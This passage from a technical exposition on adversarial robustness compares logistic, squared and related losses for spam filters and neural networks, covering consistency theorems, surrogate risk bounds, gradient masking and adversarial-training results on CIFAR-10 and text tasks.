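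The squared loss is not adversarially consistent either, though not all of these theorems cover it. Those of Bao et al. and Meunier et al. do, because they hold for any convex function of the margin. Frank and Niles-Weed exclude it by assuming that the loss never increases with the margin and approaches zero, but their counterexample does not need that assumption, as the figures of 1.020 and 1 show.

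### The price of a consistent loss

For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a filter's robust error rate exceeds its minimum by no more than the filter's robust surrogate risk exceeds its own minimum. The loss is never below the 0–1 loss, and the two have the same minimum risk under attack, so the bound follows by subtraction.

However, these losses are hard to minimise. For a spam message with an altered margin of −2, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.881, the sigmoid with τ = 1 has a slope of −0.045, and the ρ-margin loss has a slope of zero. With the last two, the slope therefore gives little or no information about how to improve a filter that starts out badly wrong.

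The robust ρ-margin risk can also have several local minima, even with one weight. Suppose every message has the feature value 1, 60% of the mail is spam, the filter has no threshold, and the budget is 0.1. With ρ = 1, the risk is 1 at w = 0. It falls to 0.4 as w rises to about 1.1, and to 0.6 as w falls to about −1.1. Gradient descent that starts at −0.1 therefore ends near −1.1, where every message has a negative score even under attack. The filter then delivers all the mail, including the spam, so its error rate is 60%.

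Minimising the logistic loss gives a positive weight and an error rate of 40% from any starting point. Starting the ρ-margin loss from the logistic solution avoids this trap, but is not guaranteed to avoid such traps in general.

The guarantees about equilibria also do not apply when the learner's loss is non-convex, because the theorems on pure equilibria in the zero-sum game and on unique equilibria in the Nash prediction game both assume that it is convex.

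Bao and colleagues compared four losses for linear classifiers on nine pairs of handwritten digits, with an attack budget of 0.1 and a shift of 0.5. The average robust error rate was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for the sigmoid and 28.6% for the logistic loss. Calibration alone cannot explain this ranking, because the hinge loss is convex and still did better than the sigmoid. On artificial data, the hinge loss came close to the lowest robust error rate when the odds changed sharply at the boundary, but not after the researchers flipped some labels near it. The logistic loss fell short in both cases. They did not test the squared loss.

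### When the logistic and squared losses are consistent

In the counterexample, both classes are equally likely at every point, which is probably not true of real mail. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows exactly when convex losses fail for distributions that have a density, meaning that no single message has a positive probability. For such a distribution, the logistic loss is adversarially consistent if and only if the classifier with the lowest robust error rate is essentially unique.

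"Essentially" means that equivalent classifiers are treated as the same. Each classifier can be described by the set of inputs it labels as spam. Two optimal classifiers are equivalent if every set that contains the overlap of their sets and lies within the union is also optimal. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives an example with one feature. Legitimate mail makes up 10% of all mail and is spread evenly between −¼ and ¼, spam is spread evenly over the rest of the range from −1 to 1, and the adversary's budget is ⅛. Labelling everything as spam is optimal, with a robust error rate of 10%. Labelling any part of the interval from −⅛ to ⅛ as legitimate gives the same error rate, because no spam can reach that interval and the adversary can move practically all legitimate mail out of it.

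The same paper proves two equivalent tests for distributions with a density. The first is whether all optimal classifiers have the same robust error rate on legitimate mail. The second is whether some optimal attack leaves no altered messages with exactly even odds. Messages with even odds cause trouble for convex losses.

If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same variance, the optimal classifier is essentially unique exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the two means. At half the distance, the adversary can move both classes onto the same distribution, so that any message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate. All the weights of a linear filter also become zero at this budget. If the two distributions have the same mean but different variances, the optimal classifier is essentially unique at every budget.

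The problem can arise even when every label is certain before the attack. Suppose legitimate mail is spread evenly between −1 and 0, spam is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two are equally common. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can move both classes onto the range from −0.5 to 0.5. When the classes differ in size, uniqueness often fails at only a few budgets in Frank's examples, but in one of them it fails at every positive budget. No general rule is known for more than one feature.

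Word counts do not have a density, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. One direction still holds: the logistic loss is consistent if an optimal attack on the surrogate leaves no messages with even odds. Discrete data can violate this condition. In the earlier example where both players had to randomise, the adversary creates even odds on both sides of 0 by moving half of the points at 0 to each side.

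#### Extending the theorem to the squared loss

Frank also assumes that the loss never increases with the margin, but a short argument extends the result to the squared loss. Cutting off any score function's scores at −1 and 1 changes no labels and cannot raise any message's worst-case squared loss. Within that range, the squared loss equals the squared hinge loss, which Frank's theorem covers. The two losses therefore have the same minimum robust risk.

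Since the squared hinge loss is never above the squared loss, any sequence of score functions that minimises the squared risk also minimises the squared hinge risk. If a sequence minimises the squared hinge risk but not the robust error rate, clipping its scores gives a sequence that minimises the squared risk but not the robust error rate. For distributions with a density, the squared loss is therefore consistent in exactly the cases where the logistic loss is.

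A linear filter cannot cut off its scores, so the squared loss can still push it in the wrong direction.

### How close to the minimum is close enough?

Consistency only describes what happens as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) also bounds the robust error rate of a filter that hasn't reached that minimum. If some classifier makes no errors under attack, any filter's robust error rate is at most its robust surrogate risk divided by φ(0). This bound is 1.44 times the risk for the logistic loss and the risk itself for the squared loss, which matches the bound derived earlier from the worst-case formula.

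If errors are unavoidable, the bound depends on how far an optimal attack keeps the odds from even. Suppose that every altered message is spam with a probability of at most ½ − α or at least ½ + α. Then

excess robust error ≤ 2.62 × excess robust risk / (φ(0) − C)

where "excess" means the amount above the minimum, and C is the lowest expected loss for an input with η = ½ − α. For the logistic loss, C is the entropy −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η). For the squared loss it is 4η(1 − η), and the bound carries over from the squared hinge loss. The table shows the number by which the bound multiplies the excess risk.

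| α | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 130 | 65 |
| 0.05 | 523 | 262 |

The smaller numbers for the squared loss are no reason to prefer it. Dividing the squared loss by 4 leaves the best filter unchanged but multiplies the numbers in its column by 4, making those numbers larger than the logistic ones.

With α = 0.1, the bound guarantees a robust error rate within 1 percentage point of the minimum only if the squared risk is within about 0.00015 of its minimum. A sample of 400 messages is far too small to measure the risk that precisely, since the standard error of the average loss is a twentieth of the standard deviation of the individual losses. The bound may be far from tight, and Frank leaves open whether it can be improved.

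In many distributions the odds change smoothly across the boundary and are even there, so no positive α exists. Frank gives another bound for these cases, which depends on how much altered mail has nearly even odds. For the two normal distributions with equal variance, this bound weakens as the budget approaches half the distance between the means and fails at that value.

### Linear filters and other restricted classes

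Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, looks for similar bounds when the learner must choose from a class H. An H-consistency bound caps the excess robust error at some function of the excess surrogate risk, both measured against the best filter in H. The bound also includes a gap term, which measures how much worse it is to use one filter from H for all inputs than to use the best one for each input.

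Zhong proves that, for convex losses that never increase with the margin and for symmetric losses such as the unshifted sigmoid, any bound valid for all distributions must allow an excess error of at least ½. This holds for linear filters and for networks with one hidden layer. Even for a filter with the lowest possible logistic risk, such a bound cannot guarantee an error rate less than 50 percentage points above the minimum. The theorem does not cover the squared loss, but the linear filter with weight 0.01 leads to the same conclusion. Its excess error is ½, and its excess squared risk approaches zero as the weight does.

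The ρ-margin loss does have a useful bound for linear filters when ρ is small enough for the class: the excess error is at most the excess risk plus the gap. But the gap can be large, as in the example with weights +1 and −1, where one group of messages lay much farther from the boundary than the other.

Convex losses do better when no message has close to even odds before the attack. If every message's probability of being spam is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, Zhong's bound for the hinge loss multiplies the excess risk and the gap by 3, provided the class allows scores of size 1. Bao and colleagues show that the logistic loss is calibrated for linear filters with weights of length 1 if |2η − 1| is always greater than tanh(ε/2), which means the best score, log(η/(1 − η)), is larger in absolute value than the budget. With a budget of 0.1, the more likely label must have a probability above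 0.525.

Under the squared loss, the best score is 2η − 1, so the same reasoning requires a probability above 0.55. This difference also comes from scale. With the loss (2 − m)², which is smallest at a margin of 2 instead of 1, the required probability falls to 0.525.

### Choosing between the two losses on finite data

A designer can't use consistency to choose between the logistic and squared losses. When scores are unrestricted and the data have a density, both losses succeed and fail on the same distributions. Neither has a guarantee that holds for all mail when the filter is linear. On a real training set, the two losses differ in how they treat large margins and mislabelled messages, but the theory leaves out both effects because it assumes unlimited data and unrestricted scores.

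The failure predicted in theory is easy to detect because scores gather around zero, so the robust risk is close to 0.693 under the logistic loss or 1 under the squared loss, the values a filter gets by giving every message a score of 0. A designer who sees such a value should compare the filter's robust error rate on held-out mail with that of always choosing the more common label. If the constant label makes fewer errors, the budget may be so large that the adversary can make spam and legitimate mail indistinguishable, in which case changing the loss will not help. If some other filter makes clearly fewer errors than both, the surrogate is the problem, and a few runs with the ρ-margin or capped squared loss, started from the logistic solution, are worth the extra computation.

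## Do the linear results hold for neural networks?

A neural network passes its input through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Its score f(x) is therefore not a weighted sum of the features, and no single vector w determines how far an attacker can move the score. Close to a given message, though, the network behaves almost like a linear filter whose weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the input, ∇f(x).

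### The gradient in place of the weights

For a small edit δ, the new score is roughly f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. The reach of the attack is then about ε‖∇f(x)‖*, and the worst-case formulas carry over:

- logistic loss: about log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖∇f(x)‖*))
- squared loss: about (|1 − m| + ε‖∇f(x)‖*)²

A small change to an earlier example shows when this fails. The linear filter gave "free" a weight of 2 and "meeting" a weight of −1. Suppose we add a hidden unit that switches on when "meeting" occurs more than 0.8 times per hundred words and subtracts three times the excess from the score. The spam message (1.5, 0.5) leaves the unit off, so the score is still 2.5 and its gradient is (2, −1).

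| ℓ∞ budget | Lowest score according to the gradient | Actual lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

With a budget of 0.7, the approximation wrongly implies that the filter will catch the message.

Gao and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every budget, but it is loose. An edit of ℓ2 length ε changes the network's scores by at most ε times the product of the norms of its weight matrices. If each of ten layers can double the length of a vector, the bound is 1,024ε, even if the scores never change by nearly that much for any input.

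For neural networks, the logistic loss is still convex in the score, but the score is no longer linear in the weights, so the average loss can have many local minima. The theorems on pure equilibria that need a convex loss also no longer apply. Gao and colleagues show that a Stackelberg equilibrium still exists for networks of a fixed width and depth with bounded weights, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it.

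Attackers also rely on the gradient. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient at the original input and changes every feature by ε in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and returning to the norm ball whenever it leaves. Against a linear filter with the logistic loss, one step finds the worst edit.

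A network can become accurate under the one-step attack without becoming robust. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on one-step attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. At the end of training, the network classified 94.2% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under ten steps of PGD. It classified 75.4% of unaltered images correctly, so the one-step attack increased its accuracy.

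The budget at which this collapse occurs depends on the training method. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* (2025) gives results for a similar network under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. One-step training from random starting points gave 43.2% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 0% at 12/255. A method that encourages similar gradients throughout the ball gave 30.1% at 12/255, but only 7.9% at 32/255. Making the network more nearly linear therefore extends the range of budgets in which one step is informative.

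### Cross-entropy and two kinds of squared loss

A network that distinguishes K classes gives each class its own score, zⱼ. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ)/Σ exp(zₖ). The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

cross-entropy = log(Σ exp(zⱼ)) − z_y

With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. This is the logistic loss, so cross-entropy generalizes the logistic loss to many classes.

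Its curvature is limited. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use this to bound the loss after an attack that changes the vector of scores by Δ:

loss after ≤ loss before + g·Δ + ¼‖Δ‖²

Here g is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label vector, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The bound holds for changes of any size, but computing Δ still requires finding a damaging attack. You and Lee report that minimising the bound makes one-step training more robust. A similar formula is exact for the squared loss on scores, where ‖Δ‖² replaces ¼‖Δ‖² and g is twice the difference between scores and targets.

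This literature uses "squared loss" for two different losses. One sums the squared differences between the scores and target values, such as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It penalises scores that overshoot their targets, just as (1 − m)² does. The other uses the softmax probabilities instead of the scores. With two classes it equals 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class. Since p cannot exceed 1, this loss always falls as the margin grows, so an attacker who maximises it never pushes a message in the wrong direction.

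Mislabelled examples, which have so much influence under the squared loss on scores, have almost none under the squared loss on probabilities, whose slope at a margin of −10 is only about −0.0002. (This loss is not convex, but it still fails the test for adversarial consistency, because a score of 0 minimises its expected value at even odds.)

Without an attack, the squared loss on scores works about as well as cross-entropy. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) compared the two on 28 tasks in text, speech and vision, averaging five runs of each. The squared loss did at least as well on 22 of them. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet reached 95.9% with the squared loss and 96.3% with cross-entropy. The largest gap in favour of cross-entropy was on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, where an EfficientNet reached 77.0% with cross-entropy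 and 74.6% with the squared loss. Hui and Belkin kept settings that others had tuned for cross-entropy, except the learning rate, but removed the softmax layer and rescaled the squared loss for tasks with 42 or more classes.

### Gains that shrink under stronger attacks

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, tested networks under attack. They used the squared loss on scores, with target vectors that reduce to −1 and +1 for two classes. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, with an ℓ∞ attack budget of 2/255.

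| Network | Loss | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Squared | 95.0 | 30.5 | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 93.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Wide ResNet | Squared | 95.0 | 37.5 | 5.4 |

The squared loss seems to make the Wide ResNet far more robust under PGD, with a gain of over 36 percentage points, but the gain is 5 points under AutoAttack. At a perturbation size of 8/255, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of all four networks to zero.

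A gap like this is a sign of gradient masking, in which the gradient reveals little about which edits would do damage. Capping the score of the linear filter from the first example at 1 is enough to cause it. The filter classifies every message as before, but the spam message's score is now 1 and its gradient is zero. An attacker who follows the gradient cannot find an edit that gets the message through, although one exists within an ℓ∞ budget of 1.

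Many published defences relied on gradient masking and later fell to stronger attacks, according to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026). This is partly why AutoAttack became the standard test. According to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), masking is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results because one of its four attacks uses no gradients.

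Rounding can also make the computed gradient of cross-entropy zero. With two classes and a margin of 20, the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) discusses such rounding errors as one reason gradient-based attacks overestimate robustness.

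Hu and colleagues point out that the squared loss also has a problem seen with linear filters. An attacker who maximises it may double an image's scores, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. They therefore attacked these networks with a form of cross-entropy instead, so this problem cannot explain the gap in the table. PGD must have missed damaging edits for some other reason.

Their theory offers limited reassurance. They prove that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer and well-separated classes, training with the squared loss keeps the decision boundary at least some fixed ℓ2 distance from the data, but they do not say how large that distance is. For inputs with d values, an ℓ2 distance of r guarantees an ℓ∞ distance of only r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.

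#### After adversarial training

Some of the advantage remains when the networks train on attacked images. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison with the squared loss on probabilities. The table gives percentage accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255. TRADES is a training method that also penalises differences between the predictions before and after an attack. It usually measures the difference between these two probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Pang and colleagues replaced that as well.

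| Study and training | Usual loss, no attack | Usual loss, AutoAttack | Squared, no attack | Squared, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, 3-step PGD | 86.9 | 37.1 | 87.3 | 40.5 |
| Hu, 7-step PGD | 84.5 | 41.9 | 84.5 | 44.8 |
| Pang, 10-step PGD | 82.5 | 48.4 | 82.1 | 49.4 |
| Pang, TRADES | 81.5 | 49.1 | 83.5 | 49.4 |

The squared losses do better under AutoAttack in every row, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. However, Hu and colleagues also trained their squared-loss networks against a different attack, which turned the score vector away from the correct target instead of maximising the loss. Their gain of about 3 points may therefore come from the better attack.

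Pang and colleagues averaged five runs, and their gain of 1 point with PGD training is several times the variation between runs. They used different learning rates for the two losses, after a preliminary test in which the learning rate mattered more than the loss. In that test, changing only the learning rate reduced accuracy under PGD with the usual loss from 53.0% to 47.5%. With a larger network and a million generated training images, the squared loss gave 88.1% without an attack and 61.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 86.0% and 60.7% in earlier work that also used a different batch size and length of training.

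Pang and colleagues' explanation resembles the argument for consistent attacks. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the network to give the same probabilities throughout the ball, even where the true probabilities change. They propose comparing the prediction at each altered input with the true probabilities at that input. For small budgets, and with absolute differences as the measure of distance, the attack then adds about

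2ε × average of ‖∇p_true − ∇p_network‖*

to the ordinary error, where both probabilities are for the correct class. Like the reach of a consistent attack, this term vanishes when the network learns the truth. Nobody knows the true probabilities of real images, so Pang and colleagues minimise the squared loss as a substitute, which is justified by an upper bound.

These comparisons are several years old, and robustness has improved since. The best network in Robey and colleagues' 2023 tests classified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Strong tests are still needed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network had an accuracy of 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a difference larger than any gain from the squared loss in the table above.

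### Should the attacker maximise the learner's loss?

Robey and colleagues argue that a surrogate loss suits the learner but not the attacker. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, so a learner who makes it small also makes errors rare. But an attacker who makes it large may not cause any errors, because the bound can rise while the 0–1 loss stays at zero.

They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has two features, three classes and scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The table adds the squared loss on scores, with targets (1, 0, 0).

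| What the attacker maximises | Edit | New scores | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.970 | 0.64 | right |
| Squared loss | (0.8, 0) | (1, −0.8, 0.8) | 0.685 | 1.28 | right |
| Best wrong score minus right score | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.920 | 0.96 | wrong |

An attacker using cross-entropy lowers the correct class's score towards those of both wrong classes at once, though the attack would succeed if just one of them overtook it. With the squared loss, the attacker moves the two wrong scores apart and leaves the correct one unchanged.

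This classifier is linear, so the problem comes from having three classes rather than from using a neural network. With two classes, the logistic loss depends only on the margin, so an attacker who maximises it exactly will find a misclassification if there is one. The argument therefore doesn't affect the worst-case logistic formula for spam filters.

#### The non-zero-sum alternative

In Robey and colleagues' formulation, the attacker finds the edit that maximises zⱼ − z_y for each wrong class j, then uses the edit with the largest difference. That edit causes an error if the difference is positive, and no permitted edit does if it is negative. The learner then minimises cross-entropy at the edited input. The game is non-zero-sum only because the two players optimise different functions. The attacker still aims only to cause errors, unlike the spammer in Brückner and colleagues' game.

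In the usual approach, both players use the surrogate, and the average worst-case loss divided by log 2 still bounds the robust error rate, as it does with two classes. Robey and colleagues also write that this approach loses all guarantees of robustness, which is too strong. Their formulation does give a tighter bound, based on 0.920 instead of 0.970 in the example. Both bounds hold only if the attacker finds the true maximum, which gradient steps on a network cannot ensure.

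In their experiments, the new method helped most clearly with robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks during training and then declines. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 46.7% at the best point to 39.9% at the end with ordinary PGD training, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with the new method. The new method offers little benefit if training stops at the best point, where the two methods reached 44.4% and 44.3% under APGD, a stronger version of PGD.

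The size of the benefit is uncertain. At the end of ordinary training, accuracy was 42.6% under APGD, supposedly the stronger attack, and 39.9% under PGD, so APGD missed edits that PGD found. Robey and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack on these networks. The new method also needs a separate attack for each wrong class, nine for CIFAR-10, which makes training much slower.

When used to test trained networks, the attack came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading models and was about five times as fast. An existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time did equally well or slightly better on all nine. The results are therefore stronger evidence for targeting individual classes than for this particular algorithm. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests developing better methods for two-level problems as a next step.

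#### Ranking classifiers by their loss

Worst-case cross-entropy can also rank a less accurate classifier above a more accurate one. Suppose one filter gives every message a margin of 0.01 under attack. It makes no errors, and its average loss is 0.688. Under the same attack, another filter gives 99% of messages a margin of −0.0001 and the rest a very large positive margin. It misclassifies 99% of messages, but its average loss is lower, at 0.686.

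Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that at every positive budget, cross-entropy and several margin-based losses can rank two classifiers in the opposite order from their robust error rates. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which cross-entropy does this. Unlike the consistency theorems, which concern what happens as a learner approaches the minimum loss, this result applies to any two classifiers a designer might compare. The designer should therefore choose between them by their errors under a strong attack.

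### Learned text classifiers

The evidence on text is thinner. None of Hui and Belkin's 14 text tasks involved an attacker, so they don't show which loss would hold up better if someone rewrote the text to avoid detection. The squared loss did at least as well as cross-entropy on 12 of the 14. The task closest to spam filtering was sorting sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, where BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 94.0% with the squared loss and 93.9% with cross-entropy. The largest gains came on recognising paraphrases in a small set of sentence pairs, where BERT scored 83.8% with the squared loss and 82.1% with cross-entropy.

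The image results do not transfer directly to text, because a spammer cannot change a word by 8/255 as an attacker can change a pixel value. A text network converts each word or part of a word into a vector, and a small step from that vector usually leads to a point that corresponds to no word. A gradient-based bound on such steps may therefore cover many changes that a spammer cannot make and miss a rewording that moves the vectors a long way.

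The linear theory still applies exactly to one common design, in which a fixed language model turns each message into an embedding and the operator trains only a linear classifier on top. Benfield and colleagues used this design for their email and review filters. Because the score is linear in the embedding, the worst-case formulas and the dual norms hold for any norm ball of embeddings. The nonlinear part of the problem is determining which embeddings a spammer can reach by rewriting a message without losing its sales pitch. If the operator also trains the language model, the score is no longer linear in anything the spammer controls, and the formulas are again only approximations.
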